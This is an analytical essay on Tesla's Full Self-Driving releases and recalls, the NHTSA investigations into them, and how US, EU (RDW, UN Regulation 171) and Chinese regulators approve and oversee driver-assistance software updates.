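This response was far faster than a recall requiring a garage visit, which would probably have missed some cars. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

The episode also shows that a beta update can affect the car even when FSD is off. Emergency braking works when a person is driving, so the fault could make the car brake suddenly even if the driver never switched FSD on. Tesla's first remedy left some customers without emergency braking until they received the correction.

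A smaller first release would probably have revealed the fault too. Tesla received 39 reports from 11,728 cars, or about one per 300 cars. If reports were equally likely from any car, a first batch of 900 cars would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one. Waiting a day or two after that batch would have kept the fault out of most of the other 10,800 cars.

### Two recalls that began with the regulator

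The first beta release, in October 2020, included a function that Tesla called "rolling stop". It let the car go through a junction at up to 5.6 mph without stopping if every road there had a stop sign. It worked only if the driver had enabled it in the settings, all the roads had speed limits of 30 mph or less, and the car had a good view and detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

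Many human drivers do the same at an empty junction. These conditions would have excluded the most dangerous cases if the car detected everyone, but its sensors could miss a cyclist, and a full stop gives both the car and its driver more time to notice one. The function stayed in the software for 15 months. On 20 January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA that month, Tesla decided to disable it and said it knew of no collisions.

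The rolling stop worked as Tesla intended, unlike version 10.3, which had malfunctioned. More testing would not have removed the rolling stop because it would not have counted as an error in any test, so somebody outside the company had to object.

The same thing happened a year later, when NHTSA raised concerns about four other behaviours on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. The beta could drive through a junction when the light had been yellow for some time, pause too briefly at a stop sign, respond poorly to changes in the speed limit, or go straight on from a lane reserved for turning. Tesla agreed to the recall on 7 February "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

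In describing the defect, Tesla wrote that the software "could potentially infringe upon local traffic laws or customs", while NHTSA wrote that it "may allow the vehicle to act unsafe around intersections". Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related and knew of no injuries. At least one of those claims cannot concern the beta, because it dates from May 2019, well before the first release.

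Tesla began the remedy, version 11.3.1, on 6 March, according to its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Improve Certain FSD Beta Driving Operations*. That was 40 days after NHTSA raised the problem, whereas Tesla began correcting version 10.3 about a day after the first complaints. The behaviours were probably harder to correct than a fault between two chips, but the filing mentions no plan to switch the feature off in the meantime.

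### What changed when the beta label went

In spring 2024, Tesla renamed the software Full Self-Driving (Supervised), starting with version 12.3.3. The website Not a Tesla App called this "more than a semantic shift" because the software had improved. The system was still Level 2, so the driver's job stayed the same. In release notes quoted by InsideEVs, Tesla told drivers to remain attentive and said the software "does not make your vehicle autonomous".

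The new name has the advantage of describing what the driver has to do, but it leaves out the reason given in the old one, that the software was unfinished and would make mistakes. A driver who no longer sees the word "beta" could reasonably conclude that Tesla has finished testing.

In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked Tesla how it decides that a feature is mature enough to lose the "beta" label, and what engineering reasons justify releasing beta features on public roads. If Tesla had a threshold for removing the label, such as a maximum rate of dangerous errors, publishing it would show whether the software had passed a test or had only been renamed.

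Tesla still releases major versions in stages. It began sending version 15 to early-access members on 21 November 2026 and planned a wide release for December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). Tesla claims in the release notes that the "critical intervention rate" improved 25-fold, but it gives no details that would let anyone check this.

The same release makes attention monitoring less strict for drivers who choose the faster driving styles. If anything, it should be stricter for them, because a faster car leaves less time to correct an error. Relaxing the check is also badly timed, since drivers tend to watch better software less. (In the version's favour, the camera can now monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses.)

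### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, into cars that broke traffic laws while using FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody.

In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. At least some of the cars seem to have stopped completely first, which makes the error especially hard to catch. A driver whose car has just stopped at a red light has good reason to think it has detected the light, so she may relax shortly before it moves off.

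Several of the incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland. The state's police and transport authority told NHTSA that the problem might be repeatable there, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with it. Similar junctions elsewhere may have the same problem.

Other cars entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic, crossed double yellow lines or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. The driver has very little time to correct this. Two cars 100 metres apart, each travelling towards the other at 50 km/h, meet in 3.6 seconds. Others went straight on from a turn-only lane, one of the behaviours in the 2023 recall. The software had changed a great deal since then, so this may not be the same fault, but it does show that a corrected behaviour can return.

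By 3 December, NHTSA had more reports.

| Source | At opening | 3 December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to NHTSA | 44 | 62 |
| Tesla's crash reports | 11 | 14 |
| Media reports | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 58 | 80 |

Electrek (2026) calls this a 60% increase, but it is 38%. Some of the new complaints may have come from owners who heard about the investigation, so the increase doesn't show that the software was getting worse.

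Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and some reports describe the car moving into an oncoming lane with little notice or chance to intervene. NHTSA has not yet determined whether these accounts are accurate. For each incident, it asked Tesla whether the car had alerted the driver and how long before the violation. For each crash, it also asked whether an attentive driver could have prevented it. Tesla's safety argument relies on the driver, but making the driver responsible protects no one if even an attentive driver could not have intervened in time.

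Tesla's reply was due on 19 January 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time, partly because of the holidays and two other NHTSA inquiries. It also told the agency that a keyword search for traffic violations had returned many unrelated records. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) records that Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand and could read about 300 a day. Tesla expected to work through the detailed questions for ten incidents a week.

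Those numbers suggest that Tesla had no ready list of the times FSD had broken traffic laws. Its engineers may well have better data on particular faults, since NHTSA's categories may not match theirs. But anyone testing a car in city traffic should be able to find the times it ran a red light without reading thousands of complaints.

In a memo of 4 March, NHTSA granted Tesla a further extension, until 13 April, to describe its tests and software changes. It limited those answers to FSD (Supervised), so they may leave out much of the beta's history. In a memo of 20 March, it gave Tesla until 17 April to submit its last accounts of individual crashes, almost three months after the original deadline. NHTSA does not appear to have closed the case, upgraded it or obtained a recall since then, so the case is probably still open. The agency's separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility has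 already advanced to an engineering analysis.

### When an update changes a familiar junction

Over-the-air updates let a carmaker correct a fault in every car within days. They also change how a car drives while its owner's expectations stay the same. A supervising driver relies on those expectations, learned from experience, to judge where the car drives well and where she has to be ready to take over.

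In January 2022, a driver with rolling stops enabled might have crossed the same empty four-way stop every morning on her way to work. Her car would have slowed to about 5 mph and continued through. After the update was installed in February, the car would have stopped there the next morning.

She may have thought the software had frozen and pressed the accelerator. If so, she was sending the car into the junction herself, perhaps without looking again for cyclists. The driver behind may also have been surprised. Suppose he was 2 metres behind at the same 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) and needed 1.5 seconds to react. If her car braked at 2 m/s², it would have stopped in about 1.6 metres, and he would have hit it before braking.

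That would usually mean a dented bumper, and the full stop is still the safer behaviour. The reverse update would be more dangerous. Suppose the car has always stopped, and the driver is used to checking for traffic once it is stationary. After the update, it rolls across the line at 2.5 m/s. If she takes 1.5 seconds to realise it isn't going to stop, and then brakes at 3 m/s², the front of the car ends up 4.8 metres past the line, probably in the path of crossing traffic.

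The remedy is to tell the commuter, before she next drives, how her car will behave on the road, for example, "Your car now stops completely at every four-way stop." Release notes can do this if they are short and specific and she reads them. A recall letter comes too late. Tesla expected to begin the February update early that month but planned to post its letters on 28 March, by which time she could have crossed the junction some 70 times.

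Keeping safety corrections separate from other changes would also help. The 2023 recall remedy arrived in version 11.3.1, part of a series that also replaced the software for motorway driving. The website Not a Tesla App warned owners that their cars would behave slightly differently the next time they merged. The new software no longer waited a predictable few seconds before changing lanes. Owners who wanted the correction for junctions therefore also had to relearn how their cars behaved at motorway speed.

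An update may also fail to correct the original fault. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, updated its cars by 17 November 2025 to keep them from passing stopped school buses. Most of the violations in NHTSA's investigation happened after that date, and the agency opened a review of the remedy in November 2026, according to Anews' *US safety regulator opens probe following reports of burn injuries* (2026). Waymo's cars have no supervising driver, but for any remote repair, the number of cars that have installed it is not evidence that it works.

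### A smaller group, or fewer roads

Xiaomi tested new driving software with a group of a thousand members, about the size of Tesla's test group in March 2021. Chinese regulators have since restricted such groups. A thousand cars are enough to find a common fault, and the one in Tesla's version 10.3 would probably have shown up among them within a couple of days.

A thousand customers are far too few to find rare errors in a month. If each used the software for 20 miles a day, together they would cover 600,000 miles, and an error that occurs once every 10 million miles would have only about a 6% chance of appearing. A company that then releases the software to hundreds of thousands of customers because the month passed without incident has learned very little about the software's deadliest errors. It should keep expanding in steps and treat each step as part of the test.

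Ford instead sold BlueCruise as a finished product but limited its hands-free mode to mapped motorways. Those roads have no traffic lights, stop signs or left turns across traffic, so most of the errors in PE25012 could hardly occur there. A map also lets a company add roads gradually and remove one where the system has failed. Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

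The San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes both happened on mapped motorways, so restricting the system to these roads doesn't prevent every crash. The restriction reduces the kinds of error drivers have to catch, but it doesn't make them any better at catching the rest.

### How well the programmes worked as tests

The makers have a serious case for large fleets. A few hundred test cars in California would be unlikely to discover a problem at one junction in Maryland, while cars in a large fleet will drive through that junction every day. Customers found the fault in version 10.3 within hours of its release. In all three beta recalls described here, Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no injuries.

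These advantages depend on the company noticing what its fleet encounters. In Joppa, NHTSA received the evidence that the failure was repeatable through the local authorities. NHTSA also raised the concerns that led to the recalls of 2022 and 2023. Tesla's fleet was large enough to produce the evidence in each case, but Tesla either did not recognise it or did not consider it a reason to act.

Training was the weakest part of the programme. Employees had some relevant experience, but customers had only a driving score and an agreement to supervise. Tesla could have required a short course and a practical test on a closed track, at least for the first few thousand customers. Attention monitoring doesn't replace training, and drivers evidently still get around it. In September 2026, the congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transport secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News,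 that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Seventeen were from that year, according to *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*. Videos posted online can't show how common this is.

Tesla limited exposure well at first by keeping the group small for months and then admitting customers in steps. But the number of cars rose about 440-fold between March 2021 and February 2023, and drivers could use the software on almost any road throughout. Before each expansion, Tesla needed to know whether drivers in the larger group would supervise the software as well as those in the smaller one, but it has not published evidence that they did.

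Tesla has more incident data than most carmakers, but outsiders can see little of it. Land Line counted 55 documents in NHTSA's public file on the visibility investigation and found that nearly all were fully redacted or were requests for redaction. Tesla's own data is also incomplete, because cabin camera images stay in the car unless the owner agrees to share them. Without those images, it is harder to tell whether a driver missed an error because she was looking away or because the car gave her no time to react.

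Tesla stopped the release of version 10.3 overnight when dozens of customers complained about a fault that nobody could defend. When dangerous driving was rarer, or Tesla considered it acceptable, the company waited for NHTSA. A rule fixed in advance would have left less to Tesla's judgement. For example, Tesla could have committed to switching FSD off at any junction where a car had run a red light, until engineers understood why. In Joppa, that might have stopped the second car from running a red light where the first had.

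## Who decides that driving software may be released

How much control a company has over releasing its software depends on where it sells its cars. Suppose a carmaker finishes an update for its Level 2 cars, which currently propose each lane change and wait for the driver to confirm it. After the update, the car can indicate and move out to overtake without the driver's confirmation, though the driver is still responsible for what it does.

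In the United States, the company could send this update to every customer tonight. In the European Union, a national authority would have to approve it first. In China, the company would have to register it with the government and might also need approval.

### The United States: makers certify themselves

American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not examine a model before it goes on sale. No federal standard sets requirements for how well lane centring or an automatic lane change must work, so the company has nothing to certify for the overtaking update. NHTSA can investigate once the cars are in use and order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable safety risk.

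The company therefore decides by itself whether the software is safe enough to release. NHTSA has to find evidence of danger after the release, which can take years, as its investigation of FSD in poor visibility shows.

Because Tesla needs nobody's permission to release software, it can fix faults quickly. It began correcting its faulty version 10.3 about a day after the first complaints. But a company can loosen a safeguard just as quickly. According to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, Tesla has recently relaxed its reminders to American FSD drivers. When an owner asked Elon Musk whether version 14.2.1 would let him text while driving, Musk replied in a post that it depended on the road situation. Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and NHTSA has since asked Tesla to explain the post.

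### Why California's test permits leave out Level 2

California requires a permit to test automated cars on its public roads, but its Vehicle Code excludes driver assistance that cannot drive without a person's active control or monitoring. The Department of Motor Vehicles applies its test permits only to Levels 3, 4 and 5. A company testing a Level 4 prototype therefore needs a permit and trained test drivers, even if someone supervises the car at every moment, while a company whose customers supervise similar Level 2 software at the same junctions needs neither.

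The exclusion is sensible for ordinary lane centring, because a permit scheme for every family car with cruise control would be excessive. It works badly for unfinished software that drives through towns. Because the level reflects the manufacturer's intentions, the company's description of its product largely determines whether the state's testing rules apply, even though that description does not change the risk to pedestrians.

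Since 2023, California law has prohibited names and advertising that would lead a reasonable person to believe that a Level 2 feature drives the car by itself. A carmaker that adds such a feature through a software update must also give the owner a notice describing the feature's functions and limits.

The state took separate action over Tesla's marketing. *Tesla Full Self-Driving Comes Out Of Beta, But Must Be Supervised* (Stumpf, 2024) mentions a false-advertising complaint that the department had brought against the company. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was misleading, and threatened a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department said it would not suspend the licence. A less misleading name may give drivers more accurate expectations,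 but the state never examined how the software drives.

### What the NTSB wants from Washington

After investigating the two BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation in April 2026 to issue guidelines for Level 2 systems. These would cover how the automation works alongside emergency braking, speed assistance and driver monitoring, and how a design can keep the driver engaged. They would also set maximum speeds based on what the whole system can handle. A guideline on maximum speeds might have kept Ford from offering hands-free driving at speeds where the car did not respond to stopped vehicles.

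The board also wants NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in new Level 2 cars. The cars would also need a data link that notifies the manufacturer of every crash the company must report, since many manufacturers now learn of crashes mainly from customers. A crash recorder would store whether the automation was available or on, whether it rejected an attempt to switch it on, which alerts it gave and which safety functions had faults.

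The NTSB separately recommended that Ford make new BlueCruise cars require emergency braking to be on and restrict how far above the speed limit a driver can set the speed.

These are good proposals, but they would not require a company to prove anything to NHTSA before releasing software, and the NTSB has no power to enforce them. In 2017, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report incidents, crashes and the miles driven with their systems on. The board closed that recommendation this year, classifying it as superseded and NHTSA's response as unacceptable. None of the new recommendations covers mileage, so NHTSA could adopt them all and still be unable to calculate crash rates.

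### Europe: approval first, with an exemption for new technology

A European manufacturer needs type approval before it sells a vehicle or a regulated component. A national authority tests an example against the rules and issues a certificate, and the manufacturer must build every copy to match. The Dutch authority, RDW, issues about 50,000 approvals a year and treats driver assistance like any other component. The manufacturer must submit any update that changes the approved system to the authority.

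UN Regulation 171 sets the rules for Level 2 systems. If a system does something these rules do not allow, its maker can apply for an exemption under Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation. UNN's *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU* (2026) describes the exemption as being for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules. Ford used it for BlueCruise. Tesla needed it too, because its system does not fully comply with Regulation 171 (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026). The European Commission has to examine whether the system is as safe as one that complies.

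An Article 39 approval is provisional at first and covers only the country that granted it. Other countries may recognise it individually. To extend it to the whole EU, the authority applies to the Commission, and a committee of national experts votes. The extension needs votes from at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the committee rejects the application, the national approvals lapse after six months.

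The vote is an important check because a manufacturer can choose which national authority to approach and has a strong incentive to pick a willing one. But the vote may come late. Tesla said on 1 September 2026 that more than 70,000 European customers were already using its system, and they would lose it if the committee voted no.

### What the Dutch authority tested

RDW approved Tesla's system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of work. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff carried out over 1,000 test runs of their own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather.

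RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars with the system had driven in Europe. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) puts the distance at 1.6 million kilometres and reports that Tesla had to meet more than 400 individual requirements. RDW checked how Tesla had collected the data, and its own experts reviewed the statistics. No American regulator does a comparable review before a release.

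RDW compared Teslas with FSD Supervised to recent Tesla models without it that meet European safety rules. This is much fairer than Tesla's own comparison with the average American vehicle, because the cars are alike. The drivers may still have differed, because the cars with FSD Supervised were test vehicles. People Tesla had selected or trained probably drove those, while ordinary owners presumably drove the others.

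The distance is also too short to show whether the system has fewer serious crashes. Tesla's manually driven cars in North America would average only about 0.5 major collisions in 1.8 million kilometres, so a system no safer than their drivers would have a 59% chance of having none. RDW's evidence could still show how often the car drifts, brakes sharply or needs correcting.

Results from customers' cars should be more informative. In June, RDW said that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". At the North American rate, we would expect about seven major collisions over that distance, so a clean record would be real evidence in the system's favour. However, RDW does not define "relevant", and TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* reasonably asks what the non-relevant incidents were.

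The distance averages about 600 kilometres per car. Most of these drivers were new to the system and probably watched it more carefully than they will after a year in which it has nearly always worked.

For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly, and it can investigate or impose measures based on those reports. It is less clear how well this will work across borders. According to ETSC, a Swiss representative asked who would analyse the data for countries that adopt the approval, and RDW replied that if something happened in such a country, it would contact the authorities there.

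### "Safer than" and "at least as safe as"

When it announced the approval, RDW said that continuous, strict monitoring of the driver made the system "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June, after the responsible minister had answered questions in the Dutch parliament, RDW published an almost identical passage describing the system as "at least as safe as" the others, without explaining the change.

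The second claim is easier to defend, but the comparison RDW describes establishes neither, because it compared Teslas with other Teslas and not with BMWs or Fords that have their own hands-free systems. In both statements, RDW bases its claim on driver monitoring. Strict monitoring probably helps, but a system that also drives in towns needs a more attentive driver than one limited to motorways, so stricter checks do not make it safer overall.

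The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) also disputes RDW's statement that correct use of the system improves road safety. In a letter to transport ministers, ETSC argues that no public evidence shows that the system adds a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance features EU law already requires, or that it creates no new risks. RDW says it cannot always give details because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information with it. RDW may be reading the law correctly, but without those details outsiders cannot verify its conclusion.

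ETSC also asks why countries should accept a system whose American version is under two federal investigations. RDW says the two versions are not comparable, which is a partly fair answer because a crash in Texas does not prove a fault in a Dutch car. But if the versions are not comparable, Tesla cannot offer billions of American miles as evidence for the European one. European testers can still learn from the American crashes what to look for, such as red lights the car misreads after stopping and fog its cameras fail to recognise.

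### Lowering the speed, changing the name

The system RDW approved in April let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. On a French motorway, this would in theory allow 195 km/h, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). On a street with a 50 km/h limit, a car using the same margin would travel at 75 km/h and need 36 metres to stop under firm braking, instead of 16.

At a European meeting on 5 May, two countries brought up the margin by which Tesla's system can exceed the speed limit. Sweden's transport administration later wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed the limit, according to TechCentral.ie. On 6 October, the German transport minister announced a compromise margin of 10%. Germany also considered the name "Full Self-Driving" somewhat misleading, and Tesla now calls the European version Tesla Assisted Driving.

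RDW approved the new name and the lower margin on 3 November. It approved stricter driver monitoring on 16 November, according to Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa*.

| | April 2026 approval | After the November changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | FSD Supervised | Tesla Assisted Driving |
| Highest margin above the speed limit | 50% | 10%, returning to zero each time the car starts |
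| Above 130 km/h, where legal | No explicit hands-on rule | Hands on the wheel |
| Looking away during a manoeuvre | Ordinary warnings | Can count at once as a full violation |
| Choosing a speed above the one displayed | No separate confirmation | The driver confirms with the steering-wheel control |

These are real improvements, and they suggest that RDW's approval had not settled the matter. RDW tested the system for a year and a half and then approved a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by 50%. That setting was cut only because of other governments.

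The committee discussed the system in June and October without voting. Its next meeting, postponed from 1 December, is on 15 December 2026, and the agenda allows for a vote. By Jakobi's count, twelve EU countries now accept the Dutch approval, most recently Italy.

France had been among the strongest critics and ran its own road tests from September. On 4 December, its transport minister said France would vote in favour, as Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports. His ministry has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France. Germany has also promised its support.

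Even so, the vote isn't certain. If the twelve countries include the Netherlands and all vote yes, adding France and Germany makes fourteen countries with roughly 62% of the EU's population. Tesla would still need the vote of at least one larger country, such as Spain, Poland or Romania, or of a few smaller ones.

### Overtaking without asking

The 02 series of amendments to Regulation 171, which countries adopted in June 2026, would make the overtaking update much easier to approve. It lets a Level 2 car start more manoeuvres without the driver's confirmation. According to ETSC, the car may do this on motorways with the driver's hands off the wheel, and on all other roads, including city streets, with the driver's hands on the wheel.

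The amendments also require manufacturers to prove more. GlobalAutoRegs lists physical tests, a safety management system, monitoring of cars in use and mandatory reports of safety-critical events to the approval authority. ETSC wrote in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that Tesla's functions appear to exceed even what the 02 series provides for.

Carmakers have a reasonable case for letting the car begin a manoeuvre without asking the driver to confirm it. A driver who has to confirm thirty lane changes per journey will soon do so by habit, so her confirmation no longer shows that she has checked the road. The prompt can also draw her eyes to the display when she should be checking the next lane. General rules are also better than a string of exemptions because every manufacturer has to meet the same tests.

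However, even a driver who confirms carelessly knows that the car is about to move sideways. If a car 1.9 metres wide starts in the centre of a 3.6-metre lane and moves sideways at 0.7 metres per second, its side reaches the line after 1.2 seconds. A driver who notices only when the car starts to move, and needs more than a second to see that another car is in the way, will correct it only after it has entered the next lane. The car should therefore announce the manoeuvre several seconds ahead and check that the driver has looked where it is going.

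Regulators can test whether the car does both, but neither guarantees that the driver has understood the traffic. ETSC raises this objection to eye tracking, and there is good evidence for it: drivers on a test track hit an obstacle while looking straight at it.

At the UN working group's January session, Norway joined China in asking for evidence that the earlier versions were safe. Norway fears that the wider uses bring assistance too close to automated driving. The group's chair said he expected the regulation to improve safety and would welcome data from any delegation. The group adopted the draft at the same session and sent it on for a final vote.

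In May, Norway also asked what safety benefit would come from extending hands-off driving to "highway-like" roads. A proposed definition covers roads with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between directions, and no junctions or crossings at road level. This sensibly excludes places where cars meet pedestrians and turning traffic, but doesn't address stopped vehicles, which were the hazard in both BlueCruise crashes.

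### China: what the ministry published and what the press reported

On 16 April 2025, within three weeks of the Xiaomi crash, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called carmakers to a meeting about driver assistance and software updates. According to its published account, the ministry told manufacturers to test driver assistance thoroughly, define its limits, inform users properly and avoid exaggerated or false advertising. The account does not mention public beta tests.

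The stronger versions came from press reports of what officials had said at the meeting. Some reports described a ban on testing unfinished software with groups of customers, and others described a requirement to get approval before changing driver assistance on cars already sold. A ban would end customer testing altogether, while an approval rule would allow it if the company could persuade the regulator. The reports also said that advertisers could no longer use terms such as "autonomous driving" for Level 2 systems.

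The ministry and China's market regulator had already published a notice on software updates in February 2025, and it is a firmer guide to a company's duties than an account of a meeting. A manufacturer must register an update before sending it out. It must also get approval first if the update changes the vehicle's approved technical parameters or adds automated driving, which in China means Level 3 or above. The overtaking update would therefore need registration, and whether it needed approval would depend on what it changed. A mandatory standard for how manufacturers manage and deliver software updates has applied to newly approved models since January 2026.

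Tesla began sending its assisted-driving software to some cars in China on 4 December 2026, according to Claims Journal, a day after Musk said he expected Chinese approval within the month. The article does not give the legal basis for the rollout, but unless Tesla already had permission, the rollout seems inconsistent with a complete ban on limited releases.

### Evidence, speed and the people outside the car

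The table shows what the overtaking update would face in each system.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | No federal approval | The authority tests it against Regulation 171, or examines it under Article 39 | Registration, and approval for some changes |
| After release | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall | The authority monitors it and can impose measures | Regulators can order a recall |
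| Who can object before customers get it | Nobody with power to stop it | The approving authority | The ministry |

Europe demands the most evidence before release. But that evidence is strongest on ordinary driving and weakest on rare, serious crashes, which testers are unlikely to encounter in 1.8 million kilometres. The American system collects better evidence after release. ETSC, though critical of the American approach, says Europe is "driving blind" by comparison, because American manufacturers must report crashes to a central authority. It wants an independent EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems. Such an agency would be worth having whatever the committee decides in December, since customers in a dozen countries may already use Tesla's system.

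Prior approval can delay corrections, but in each case on record, most of the delay came before the company agreed, or a regulator insisted, that something needed to change. RDW approved the lower speed margin four weeks after the German compromise, which had come five months after the first objections. In the United States, where Tesla needed no approval, rolling stops stayed in the software for 15 months because the company did not consider them a fault. In China, Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 cars in September 2025 to improve their motorway assistance by software update, almost six months after the fatal crash.

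A regulator could keep most of the speed and most of the control by treating updates differently according to their direction. A company should be able to switch a dangerous feature off immediately and tell the authority the same day. An update that widens what the car does, or relaxes how it checks the driver, can wait for approval. (Some updates do both, and even switching a feature off can surprise a driver.)

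People outside the car have the least say everywhere. In the United States, no one can object on a pedestrian's behalf until the software is already on the road. In Europe, governments can, and their pressure lowered the speed at which a Tesla may approach a pedestrian. But RDW's account gives no separate results for pedestrians or cyclists, and the system could be worse for them even if its average result is good. Even an authority that publishes nothing else about a test could publish those results without revealing how the software works.
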